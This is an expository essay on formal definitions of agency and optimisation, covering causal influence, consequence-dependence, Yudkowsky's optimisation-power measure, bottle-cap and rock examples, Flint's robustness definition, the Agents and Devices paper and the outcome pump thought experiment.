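# Outcomes, Consequences and Causal Influence in Formal Definitions of Agency

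## Outcomes, consequences and causal influence

In the theory of agency, an agent is roughly a system that acts as if it were trying to push the world in some direction. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use the word this way in their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, which studies agency with causal models, and they apply it to bacteria, football teams and governments as well as to people. A formal definition has to specify which property makes such a system an agent. One candidate is that certain outcomes are more probable when the system is present. Another is that the system's behaviour depends on what the behaviour leads to. A third is causal influence, which means that changing what the system does changes something else. A person watering a lawn usually has all three properties, so everyday talk about agents rarely needs to separate them. Simpler systems can have one without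 the others, and when several systems act on the same surroundings, it gets hard to tell which properties each of them has.

### An argument over a name

A short exchange on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI safety, did not separate the three properties. It took place in late 2025 in the comments under Steven Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, an essay on why people disagree so sharply about how hard it will be to make powerful AI systems safe. One commenter proposed the term "outcome influencing system", or OIS, for any system that uses its capabilities to influence reality towards the outcomes it prefers. The term covers people and organisations as well as AI.

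The proposal is apparently Tristan Trim's. *Tristan's Projects*, an index page that gives Trim's contact address, lists one contributor to the idea, who asks for collaborators or for someone to find enough flaws to justify dropping it. Trim elsewhere calls the document that sets out the proposal a work in progress.

Another commenter in the thread doubted that the term would catch on, because it was clunky and other people on the site would already be using it if it were going to stick. The commenter added that nobody needed to memorise it, since a three-word description of "consequence-dependent processes" can be rephrased in endless ways.

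In the reply, Trim defended each word of the name. "Consequence" is appealing because it implies causation, but Trim chose "outcome" to ground the vocabulary in mathematics, since probability theory already uses the word. Trim preferred "system" to "process" because an OIS is a physical thing that can perform actions, and "influencing" to "steering" because steering suggests especially competent influence. That suggestion is misleading when two agents with incompatible goals and similar abilities share an environment. In such a case, Trim wrote, "It is not true that either agent steers. Both agents influence."

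Trim also read the commenter's passing phrase "consequence-dependent" as describing something different from an OIS. The phrase reminded Trim of the outcome pump, an imaginary device that selects what happens by its result. On this reading, a consequence-dependent process has some kind of acausal connection to its consequence and need not make that consequence more likely. An OIS, by contrast, works through ordinary causes and does make some outcomes more likely than others. Trim was unsure whether the commenter, who had not defined the phrase, meant this.

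One writer chose these terms in a comment thread, and they are not established in the wider literature. The exchange does run into a real difficulty, though, because the word that Trim borrowed from probability theory means much less than the proposal requires.

### What probability theory supplies

In a simple example, three things can vary in a garden: whether it rains today, whether the sprinkler runs, and whether the grass is green this evening. The *sample space* is the set of all eight possible combinations. An *outcome* is one of these combinations, such as (rain, sprinkler off, green). An *event* is a set of outcomes. "The grass is green" is an event with four outcomes. A *random variable* is a function that assigns a value to every outcome. For example, "the sprinkler" assigns each outcome the value on or off. Each outcome has a probability, these probabilities add up to 1, and the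 probability of an event is the sum of its outcomes' probabilities.

*Conditioning* is how the probabilities change when someone learns that an event has happened. The observer throws out every outcome in which it did not happen and rescales the rest:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

An outcome in this sense does not include causes. The triple (rain, off, green) is a complete outcome, but it doesn't specify whether the grass is green because of rain, a gardener or paint, or whether anybody wanted it green. To define an "outcome influencing system", Trim therefore has to add causal influence, which connects the outcome to the system, and preferences, which identify the outcomes the system is influencing reality towards.

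Preferences are the more awkward addition. Trim locates a thermostat's preferences in the position of its temperature knob, a physical feature that one can find and turn. But Trim also counts a bottle cap as an OIS because it makes water more likely to stay in the bottle, and a cap has no equivalent of the knob. The only evidence that it "prefers" anything is the change in probability itself. For systems like that, the preference clause adds nothing to what this report calls *outcome shift*, the change in an outcome's probability between a world with the system and a stated baseline without it.

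Defining causal influence requires more structure than a sample space, usually a causal model, which Huber defines compactly in *Intervening is Conditioning*. Some variables are exogenous, meaning that their values come from outside the model. Every other variable has an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables. The *causal graph* has an arrow into each variable from every variable on which its equation depends. If the arrows form no cycles, the values of the exogenous variables determine all the others, so a probability distribution over the exogenous variables determines one over the whole sample space.

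An *intervention*, written do(a), deletes the model's equation for one variable, fixes that variable at a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. The modified model then determines the effects. A system has *causal influence* on a variable if setting the system's action in this way changes the variable's probability distribution.

### Mr Jones's sprinkler

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate agency with a Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes his grass green. A small addition to their example pulls the ideas apart. Suppose that it rains with probability 1/2, that Jones waters only when it does not rain, and that either rain or the sprinkler is enough to keep the grass green. Rain is the exogenous variable, and there are two equations:

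- sprinkler = on if the day is dry, off if it rains
- grass = green if it rains or the sprinkler is on, brown otherwise

The first equation is Jones's *policy*, the rule that determines what he does from what he observes. It makes him perfectly predictable to anyone who can see the weather. He can still be an agent on the account of MacDermott and colleagues, who require only that a decision could, in some sense, go either way.

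The equations permit only two of the eight outcomes in the sample space, (rain, off, green) and (dry, on, green), each with probability 1/2. An observer would record "green" every evening, whether the sprinkler was on or off, so P(green | on) and P(green | off) are both 1. These records would give no sign that the sprinkler affects whether the garden is green.

If we intervene to hold the sprinkler off whatever the weather, we remove Jones's equation and keep the grass's equation. The possible outcomes become (rain, off, green) and (dry, off, brown), again with probability 1/2 each, so P(green | do(off)) = 1/2. Holding the sprinkler on gives P(green | do(on)) = 1. The sprinkler therefore has a large influence on the grass, even though the two are uncorrelated under Jones's policy because he waters on exactly the days when the lawn would otherwise go brown.

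The same garden also gives an example of the opposite case, correlation without causal influence. The sprinkler and the rain are perfectly correlated, with P(rain | off) = 1 and P(rain | on) = 0. But P(rain | do(off)) and P(rain | do(on)) are both 1/2, because turning the sprinkler on or off does not affect whether it rains.

Even a careful study of the probabilities would not reveal which way the causes run. Suppose a magical sprinkler controls the weather. A coin decides whether it runs, rain falls exactly when it stays off, and the grass behaves as before. This garden has the same two outcomes as Jones's, with the same probabilities. But here holding the sprinkler off brings rain, so the grass stays green with probability 1. The same intervention therefore has different effects in the two gardens, even though every event has the same probability in both. Calling something an outcome thus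 doesn't specify who or what brought it about.

Huber complicates the contrast between observing and intervening by arguing that intervening is itself a special kind of conditioning. Someone who merely learns that the sprinkler is off conditions on that fact. Someone who learns that an outsider has *made* it off knows more than that, and ought to condition on the total evidence: the sprinkler is off, and the background circumstances are whatever they would have been anyway. For the garden this means finding the chance of green grass separately for each kind of weather, with the sprinkler off, and then weighting by how often that weather comes:

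P(green | do(off)) = P(green | off, rain) × P(rain) + P(green | off, dry) × P(dry)

If Jones never forgets to water on dry days, the formula is undefined, because a dry day with the sprinkler off has probability zero and P(green | off, dry) is zero divided by zero. Huber acknowledges such gaps and notes that one can always go back to the model's equations, which here give brown grass. The formula is also defined if Jones is less reliable. Suppose he forgets to water on one dry day in ten, for reasons unconnected with the weather or the lawn. Then P(green | off, dry) is 0, the weighted sum is 1/2, and plain conditioning gives P(green | off) = 10/11, or about 0.91.

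So the two numbers still differ widely even if both operations count as conditioning. The classification changes, and Huber thinks this matters for decision theory. At least one version of causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, becomes a form of evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by what they are evidence for, provided that the agent takes all of its evidence into account. For judging whether a sprinkler influences a lawn, the contrast between finding it off and switching it off is unchanged.

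### Influence, outcome shift and dependence on results

Outcome shift compares the world with Jones to a world without him, so calculating it also requires choosing which world without him to use. If the sprinkler would stay off in his absence, the chance of green grass without him is 1/2 and his outcome shift is +1/2. If a timer would run it every day, the chance is already 1 and his shift is zero. If a coin would decide each morning, the chance is 3/4 and his shift is +1/4. Jones does the same thing in all three cases, but his shift changes with the baseline, so a claim that a system "makes an outcome more likely" needs to specify one.

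Causal influence does not depend on that choice, since it compares one setting of the action with another. But it always depends on which variables someone has chosen to include in the model. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if Mr Jones's sprinkler broke, he would have no agency relative to a model containing only the sprinkler and the grass, though he could still stroll around the garden, and a model that included his walks would show that.

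Neither quantity shows whether Jones waters *because of* what watering does. A valve that opens whenever a rain sensor is dry would follow the same policy as Jones and produce the same two outcomes with the same probabilities, and every intervention on the sprinkler would give the same result. But if the lawn were replaced before the season started with one that stays green without water, Jones would find that watering no longer achieved anything and stop, while the valve would still open on every dry day. Jones's behaviour, unlike the valve's, has *consequence-dependence*, meaning that it would differ if it led to different results.

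The change has to come early enough for Jones to adapt to it. Dyeing the grass green one afternoon, after he has settled on his routine, would not show why he has that routine. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of change in their graphs. The later case of a mouse on ice turns the idea into a formal test.

Consequence-dependence can also occur without any outcome shift. Suppose a gardener waters a lawn only if watering makes no difference to it. He never waters an ordinary lawn, but he waters a lawn that needs no water every day. His behaviour depends closely on its results, yet he doesn't change the chance of green grass in either case. Trim was right that dependence on a consequence does not imply making the consequence more probable.

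The table sets the three side by side on the ordinary lawn, with a sprinkler that stays off as the baseline.

| Who or what runs the sprinkler | Chance of green grass | Change in that chance from setting the sprinkler on instead of off | Outcome shift | Behaviour on a lawn that needs no water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 1 | +1/2 | +1/2 | stops watering |
| Valve with rain sensor | 1 | +1/2 | +1/2 | unchanged |
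| Contrary gardener | 1/2 | +1/2 | 0 | starts watering |

The contrary gardener's row also shows how influence differs from outcome shift. His sprinkler would affect the outcome if he used it, but he doesn't. Influence concerns what an action would do if someone set it from outside, while outcome shift concerns how the system's actual policy changes the odds.

### How a result can shape the behaviour that produces it

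Consequence-dependence seems paradoxical because the consequence comes after the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues describe the loop in Jones's case as a sort of backwards causality. Consequence-dependence can arise in at least three ways, some much stranger than others.

In *selection among histories*, something allows only histories that end in a certain way, so the behaviour in the surviving history depends on how that history ends. The outcome pump is an example.

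A system with a model or a learning process contains a forecast of the effects of its behaviour, or traces of the effects of similar past behaviour, and these drive what it does now.

In a *logical link*, the behaviour and the result both follow from the same facts about a computation, so one can depend on the other even though no signal passes between them. For example, two copies of one program must return the same answer.

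Jones's case belongs under the model or learning process and involves no backward causation. He saw brown grass last summer, so before he touches the tap he already expects brown grass this summer unless he waters. MacDermott and colleagues take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett a ranking of such processes by whether a system adapts through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species in a cooling climate may grow warmer fur over many generations. Natural selection counts as a learning process here, despite its name, because it works on results that earlier organisms have already had within a single history and never compares whole histories by their endings.

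Trim's interpretation of "consequence-dependent" fits selection among histories and the logical link. It leaves out Jones, who is the ordinary case and quite possibly the one the commenter had in mind. The same comment called "consequence-steering processes" a core source of concern and described them as common to humans and AIs. That sounds like planning and learning, which don't require acausality. If so, the two writers' views were closer than the reply suggests, since many of the systems Trim wants to call outcome influencing systems, including people and companies, influence outcomes by adjusting to results.

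### Steering and forcing

In the cases that follow, a system steers towards a target set of outcomes if its behaviour depends on which results that behaviour has and, through that dependence, makes the target set more likely. A target set is an event, such as "the grass is green". Jones steers towards green grass. The valve keeps the grass just as green but doesn't steer towards it, because its behaviour doesn't depend on its results, though whoever fitted the valve may well have steered towards green grass. The contrary gardener's behaviour does depend on its results, but it doesn't make green grass more likely, so he doesn't steer towards it either.

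The definition includes "thereby" because a system can depend on one result and make another more likely by accident. Suppose that Jones doesn't care about his lawn but waters it on dry days because he enjoys the hiss of the spray. The grass is green every evening, and his behaviour depends on its results. But he would keep watering if the lawn needed no water, and he would stop if the sprinkler were silent. His target is the hiss, and the green grass is a side effect. An observer who looked only at which outcomes his behaviour made more likely would have picked the wrong target.

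On a stronger reading of "steers", a system steers towards an event only if it can *force* the event, meaning that it has a choice that secures the event whatever everyone else does. Jones, alone in his garden, meets even this standard if the weather counts as one of the others, because turning the sprinkler on guarantees green grass whether or not it rains.

If Jones has a neighbour who wants the lawn brown and who shuts the stopcock before Jones can water on half of the dry days, the grass is green with probability 3/4. Without Jones the probability would be 1/2, and without the neighbour it would be 1, so each changes it by 1/4 in the direction they want. Each would also act differently if the stopcock or the sprinkler had a different effect, so both steer in the working sense. Neither can force the outcome they want, because Jones may find the water off and the neighbour can't stop the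 rain.

So Trim's remark that rivals of similar ability influence but do not steer is correct if steering means forcing, and mistaken on the weaker definition. Trim's own phrase, "especially competent influence", falls somewhere between the two definitions, and Trim sets no threshold for how competent the influence has to be.

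## A bottle cap and a rock: making an outcome likelier without responding to it

Some definitions of optimisation consider only how the world ends up. Under these definitions, a system optimises for something if the world comes out much higher in some ranking than it would have without the system. Most of them define an "optimiser" rather than an "agent", but the two ideas are much the same. The rain-sensor valve in Mr Jones's garden made green grass more likely, although its behaviour didn't depend on the results. A bottle cap likewise makes water more likely to stay in a bottle. People have argued since 2018 about whether a definition that counts the cap as an optimiser can be right.

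### Optimisation power in bits

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), proposed a number for how hard something has pushed the world up a ranking. The recipe is to count the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divide by the number of all outcomes, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / all outcomes)

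The best of eight outcomes scores 3 bits, the second best scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, and the worst scores 0. Each extra bit means a target half the size. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, since real targets can be tiny. For example, shuffling the letters of a book until they made a play as good as Shakespeare's would take far more than a trillion tries.

Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, and it fails if there are infinitely many. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and a co-author, 2023) therefore uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. Yudkowsky's essay already allows for this. The score is then −log₂ of the default probability of getting an outcome at least as good as the actual one.

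Suppose somebody knocks over an open bottle, and the water stays in with probability 1/8. Only two outcomes matter, "in" and "out", so plain counting gives 1 bit for keeping the water in. Using the default distribution instead gives −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. A cap that always keeps the water in scores 3 bits, and so does a person who always catches the bottle in time. The outcome shift is 7/8 in both cases. A narrower target can raise the score much more than the shift. If the default probability were 1/1024, the shift would be 0.999 and the score would be 10 bits.

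A good outcome can also be luck, so MacDermott and a co-author score an action by averaging over its possible outcomes. A loose cap that holds half the time gets 3 bits when it holds and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 1.5. But by the same calculation, doing nothing gets 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 bits, even though nothing has changed. Their follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), lists conditions that this measure fails, including that no improvement should score zero.

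A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Coming second out of three seems to deserve more credit if second is nearly as good as first than if it is barely better than last. Utilities record such differences, but adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the preferences, so it shouldn't change the score either. One attempt measures every utility relative to the worst outcome and bases the score on the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Rescaling doesn't affect this score, but it depends far too much on the worst outcome. If "in" and "out" are the only outcomes, all of the utility above the worst comes from "in", so the cap and the person both score 0. Adding an exploding bottle that is vastly worse than a spill and has probability zero raises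 both scores to almost 3. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reports the same fragility but predicts that the extra outcome will lower the score, whereas it raises the score under the formula here. Another version, by John Wentworth, turns the utilities into a probability distribution and measures in bits how well an action's results match it, but doubling every utility then doubles the difference in bits between two actions.

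*Optimisation Measures* states six conditions for a utility-based score and proves that any score meeting all six is just the expectation of a rescaled utility function. A proposal by Scott Garrabrant drops the condition that an action's score is the average of its outcomes' scores. Instead, an action's score is the size of the smallest change to the default distribution that would have achieved an equally good result. Under this proposal, doing nothing scores 0, and a cap that holds seven times in eight scores about 2.1 bits. A perfect cap's score is infinite, because the proposal's measure of distance puts an outcome distribution with no chance of a spill infinitely far from a default that allows spills.

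None of these repairs distinguishes the cap from the person, because every formula uses only the default distribution, the achieved distribution and the preferences, and these are the same in both cases.

### Accepting or rejecting the cap

Trim counts a bottle cap as an outcome influencing system and says that in some sense it does want to keep the water in. Its capabilities are extremely fragile, though, because it works only while it is screwed on and cannot put itself back. Trim also applies the idea to a ball rolling downhill, saying that the ball's roundness expresses a preference for rolling, that the ball and gravity together prefer to roll down hills, and that only the ball, gravity and the hill together prefer the ball to be at the bottom. Trim means "preference" technically, as the same kind of thing as a human preference. Trim finds the definition's breadth frustrating but would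 still rather include many cases and sort them afterwards. One reason is that a well-optimised object can be dangerous within its domain even if it "isn't actually an optimizer".

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan treats the cap as a rigid object and identifies the optimiser as whoever designed it to keep water in. He wanted a definition that someone could check against a program's source code, because people who train a controller by optimisation may not realise that the controller has started optimising for something itself. A score based on the final state of the world doesn't help, because it requires running the program first.

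Yudkowsky's account adds a condition to the formula, and Filan grants that this condition already excludes the cap. Something counts as an optimiser only if no simpler description is adequate. A coin that always lands heads can be described without saying that it wants to, and the cap can be described as "a rigid object of this shape". Filan is uneasy about relying on this condition, because a system that optimises badly in complicated ways should surely still count even when its source code makes it easy to predict. Yudkowsky accepts that the condition depends on the observer, and notes that a powerful enough mind could model a human brain as it would the moving parts of a machine.

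So Filan uses his liver as an example, since it has no such short description. Without it he would be dead and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would make him richer. Judged by what would happen otherwise, the liver is superb at optimising his bank balance. That is plainly the wrong way to describe an organ that breaks down toxins and makes proteins.

One reader replied that the cap and the liver are both products of real optimisers, and suggested calling them "downstream from an optimiser". That wording proved too loose, because Holiday Inns would not exist without natural selection, and so natural selection would count as downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns. In a later review of the post, Filan still held that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works, but knew of no definition that captured it.

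In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) consider a similar object, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe and reduce the flow of water. They don't count it as an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, a test that the later case of a mouse on ice makes precise. The rock is in one respect a cleaner example than the bottle cap, since nobody made it to fit.

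### The world without the system

Like outcome shift, all of these scores depend on the baseline. The same cap that scores 3 bits on a falling bottle scores about 0.01 bits on a quiet shelf, where the water would have stayed in 99 times out of 100 without the cap. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave the example of getting tacos, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score largely measures the surroundings. This commenter considered finding the right default distribution to be the entire problem. Another reader defended Yudkowsky's measure as a record of how surprised someone who believed there was no optimiser would be to see the world end up so high in the ranking. A third objected that, by this measure, nothing would ever be an optimiser to someone who knew everything.

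In the discussion of *Optimisation Measures*, a reader quoted a related worry from Demski's *Meaning & Agency* (2023). It uses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, but he is confident about where they will end up. A natural baseline has the friend turning at random at each junction. Yudkowsky doesn't believe this baseline, because he expects the friend to reach the airport whichever way the car turns. To construct it, he has to forget that the friend is an agent while keeping everything else he knows, which requires already knowing where the agent is. Demski concludes that the measure is better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one. The baseline is easy to construct for a bottle cap, which one can unscrew, but harder when there are several agents, as the example of the two heating controllers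 illustrates later.

A bad baseline can also hide a real optimiser. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well while the master Shin Jinseo stands unnoticed behind him, ready to take over if he vanishes or plays badly. Suppose Filan wins 70% of these games and the master would win 95%. Filan's presence then lowers his side's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, though he picks every move in order to win. A commenter replied that anyone who cared only about his side winning would let the master play, so perhaps Filan's goal is to win by himself. But Filan doesn't know the master is there, and the commenter concedes that such mistakes are hard to account for. The definition of steering used here has the same weakness, because it counts Filan as steering towards a win only against a baseline in which the master stays out of the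 game.

### Coming back after a disturbance

One reader of Filan's post imagined a super-intelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It does no better than a normal cap until somebody tries to take it off.

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint bases a definition on this kind of robustness. An optimising system moves towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still reaches the same answer. A building site recovers similarly. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day.

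The cap fails this test because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there. The target set is therefore no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. Flint compares this to a rock on a beach, which remains a rock without moving towards anything. A ball in a valley passes, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even after a push. Flint calls it a weak optimising system. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system stronger, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it.

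The barrier changes where rolling downhill leads, but the ball rolls downhill anyway, so its behavior doesn't depend on the consequences. Flint's test therefore doesn't measure consequence-dependence, and even a system containing the rock could pass it. If the current in a pipe always carried a loose rock back to the same narrow spot, the pipe, water and rock together would return to a small target set after a disturbance, even though nothing in them responded to whether the flow had stopped.

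Alex Altair, who writes the wiki of the research group Dovetail, accepts this consequence. The wiki's page *Defining optimization* counts simple attractors like the ball as optimisers, though rather boring ones, and treats agents as the more interesting class. It also states that the field has no accepted formal definition yet.

Flint's definition applies to whole systems, and he declines to say which part does the optimising. A person working to earn money, together with the economy, is an optimising system, but the question of whether the person's liver is the optimiser has no answer, like the question of whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting". Trim similarly attributes the preference for the bottom only to the ball, gravity and the hill together. This approach is sensible for some purposes, but it leaves a serious gap for anyone who wants to know which component is the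 agent, and Kenton and colleagues object to it for this reason. Flint suggests looking for places where a microscopic change would redirect the whole system to a new target, such as the memory cells that hold the robot's goal. Kenton and colleagues reply that it is unclear how this would identify the decisions in a causal model, because intervening on almost any variable changes the distribution of outcomes.

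### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Yudkowsky's condition about simpler descriptions into a calculation. They describe a system in two ways. As a *device*, it is a rule from inputs to outputs. As an *agent*, it is a goal plus the assumption that the system mostly picks the best action for that goal. They average over many possible devices to get the probability M_d of the observed behaviour, and over many possible goals to get M_g. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

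P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They illustrate the idea with a falling stone. Newton's laws predict the curve of its path, which "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if below the set temperature" and "keep near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The case for the agent description is strong for the move-choosing network of the Go program AlphaGo, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and the mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

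In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. It can be described as a device, which reacts only to its last move and the cell in front of it, or as an agent, which wants to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each description assigns to a path, so the description with the lower number fits the path better.

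| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, with probability 0.92 |

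The straight path favours the agent description by more than 900 to 1. An agent can also be clumsy, as the 66-step path shows, or change its mind. The change of balloon counts as agency only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for changes of goal in that run. Without that allowance, the figure for the agent description is 92.1, and the device description is favoured instead.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out a problem with reading a high score in bits as evidence of an optimiser. If every possible optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence *against* an optimiser, however unlikely it was by chance. Bayes' rule handles this problem by comparing how probable the result is with an optimiser and without one.

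The answer still depends on the observer, as Orseau and colleagues acknowledge, and the choice of weights for the descriptions makes a large difference. If the weights depend only on program length, the agent description can never beat the device description by much, because "work out the best action for this goal and do it" is itself a fairly short device. Penalizing computation time fixes that but can make everything look like an agent, since the time agents spend planning isn't counted. The paper suggests a penalty on goals to compensate. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) roughly approximates the same comparison by sampling policies at random, and calls Orseau's definition more elegant.

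One of two problems Kenton and colleagues raise is that very small choices leave nothing to compress. Suppose someone can either catch a falling bottle or let it fall. The possible devices are "always catches" and "never catches", and the possible goals are "water in" and "water out". If the person catches the bottle, one device and one goal fit, so with equal weights the probability that the person is an agent stays at 1/2. It would still be 1/2 after a hundred more catches, because "always catches" and "wants the water in" predict the same thing.

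They also object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may count something as an agent because its behaviour happens to be optimal. Their example is the rock in the pipe, which seems weak to me because "it stays where it is" is about as short as a device description can be. AlphaGo's network is a better example. If the organisers of a match reversed the rules so that the usual winner lost, a network that had finished training would keep playing the moves that used to win, and a long record of excellent Go would not reveal this.

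### The three properties, with and without the maker

The cap has causal influence, because P(in | do(cap on)) = 1 and P(in | do(cap off)) = 1/8. Its outcome shift relative to an open bottle is 7/8. To test for consequence-dependence, suppose the bottle holds a fizzy drink that will burst it if the cap is tight. A person who wanted to save the drink would loosen the cap, but the cap stays as tight as somebody left it. It therefore does not steer, even though it has the same effect on an ordinary falling bottle as a person who catches it. The rock in the pipe also has causal influence and shifts the outcome, but is not consequence-dependent.

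The answer changes for the cap if the system includes its maker. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat whose heater is rewired to cool the room. The thermostat carries on as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, and they think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. Likewise, a company would change its caps if they burst bottles. Yudkowsky calls such things "optimized" objects. A Toyota Corolla, for example, is valuable for what it helps people do. Flint objects to including the creating process in the case of a tree. He argues that natural selection may explain how the tree came to exist, but it doesn't drive this tree to grow.

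Including the maker doesn't make the rock case one of responding to the outcome, unless a plumber chose the rock for its size. The liver's maker is evolution, which responds to results, but not to Filan's bank balance. If healthy people suddenly earned no more than sick ones, livers would still evolve to keep their owners alive as long as survival helped them have children.

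## The outcome pump: selecting what happens by its result

The *outcome pump* is an imaginary device that responds only to the result, unlike a bottle cap, which keeps water in without responding to whether the water stays in. The phrase "consequence-dependent" made Trim think of the pump. Yudkowsky introduced it in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), an essay about how hard it is to specify exactly what one wants. The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen result occurs. If its owner chooses heads and then tosses a coin, the owner sees heads.

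In the essay, someone in a wheelchair uses the pump to get their mother out of a burning building. The user sets it so that a reset becomes less likely the further she is from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has a regret button, and pressing it almost always triggers a reset. A burning beam then crushes the user before they can reach the button, so the button doesn't trigger a reset.

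In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky describes how a similar device, which he invented for a science fiction story, changed his view of intelligence. He had thought of natural selection and human intelligence as opposites, one blind and the other able to look ahead. The device neither evolved nor thought, but it still restricted what could happen. If C had to happen, then B had to happen earlier to cause C, and A had to happen before that to cause B. This third example led him to the general idea of an optimisation process, which squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible. He liked this wording because "goal" suggests desire, which the pump lacks. But the wording also hides how each process reaches its outcome, including the pump's unique reliance on time travel.

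### The pump as conditioning

A *history* is a complete course of events, so it is one outcome in the sense of probability theory. Let P(h) be the probability of history h with the pump switched off, and let k(h) be the probability that the pump keeps h instead of resetting it. The history that finally survives is h with probability

P_pump(h) = P(h) × k(h) / (the sum of P × k over all histories)

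This holds because every reset restores the same starting point. Each run has probability P(h) × k(h) of producing h and keeping it, so the number of earlier resets doesn't change the odds between two surviving histories. If k is 1 for histories that contain the result and 0 for all others, the formula is ordinary conditioning on the result. Yudkowsky's pump can also make a result more likely without guaranteeing it. If it resets 99% of heads and 1% of tails, even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

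Conditioning does not change the relative odds of the surviving histories. If a firefighter is a thousand times more likely to carry the mother out than an explosion is to throw her out, the firefighter remains a thousand times more likely when the pump is set only to "outside the building". The disaster in the essay depends on the graded setting, which makes the pump more likely to keep some histories than others. If the pump is ten thousand times more likely to keep a history in which she lands far away than one in which the firefighter carries her out, the explosion becomes ten times more likely than the firefighter.

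Yudkowsky adds that the time machine will break before it delivers a result that is too unlikely. The formula also covers this case, because a breakdown ends the resets too. If the machine breaks in one run in a million and the wish comes true in one run in a billion, the user is a thousand times more likely to end up with a broken machine than with the wish.

### Whether the pump makes its result more likely

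The pump makes its consequence more likely, contrary to Trim's view that a process like this need not. On a coin toss, its outcome shift is +1/2 relative to the switched-off pump. A graded pump also raises the chance of what it selects for. The average of k among surviving histories is E[k²] / E[k], where E is the average under the ordinary probabilities. This is greater than E[k] unless k is the same for every history, in which case the pump ignores what happens.

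Trim's remark has some merit if it concerns a single run. The coin leaves the hand with its usual spin and has its usual chance of landing heads. A film of the surviving toss would show no force pushing the coin towards heads, and nothing in that run aims at heads. The change in probability appears only across resets.

Whether the pump steers depends on where one draws its boundary. The reset mechanism alone follows a fixed rule, like the valve with a rain sensor. If it were set to heads and given a coin with two tails, it would keep resetting until the mechanism broke. But suppose the pump is set to "owner gets out", and its owner is lost in a building with two doors and picks one at random. In the history that survives, the owner picks the door that leads outside. If a builder had swapped the exits, the owner would have picked the other door, despite not knowing where either leads. The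 pump and the period it resets therefore steer as a whole, although the owner does not.

The whole system can also force its result unless it breaks down, because the history that survives the resets includes whatever choices by other people the result requires. If two pumps had incompatible targets, no history could satisfy both, so time would reset until one of them broke.

### Copying success without a time machine

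A system in ordinary time can't discard its failures, but it can look up what people did when the result occurred and do the same. In an invented example, people have to move a heavy wardrobe. Someone who asks a neighbour for help succeeds if the neighbour agrees, which has probability 0.4, while someone who works alone succeeds with probability 0.3. In the records, half of the people asked for help.

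| History | Ordinary probability | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|
| Asks, neighbour agrees | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Asks, neighbour refuses | 0.30 | 0 |
| Works alone, succeeds | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Works alone, fails | 0.35 | 0 |

A system that samples its action from the successful records asks 57% of the time. In every successful record where someone asked, the neighbour agreed, so the system predicts that the neighbour will agree. The neighbour actually agrees only 40% of the time. The system's real success rate is 0.57 × 0.4 + 0.43 × 0.3, or about 36%, compared with 40% for always asking.

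An outcome pump attached to an ordinary person from the records would also produce asking 57% of the time, but it would succeed 100% of the time. The two systems differ only in what happens after the action. The pump discards histories in which the neighbour refuses, while the system in ordinary time only assumes they won't happen. Intervening on the person's action would leave the probability of the neighbour's answer unchanged at 0.4.

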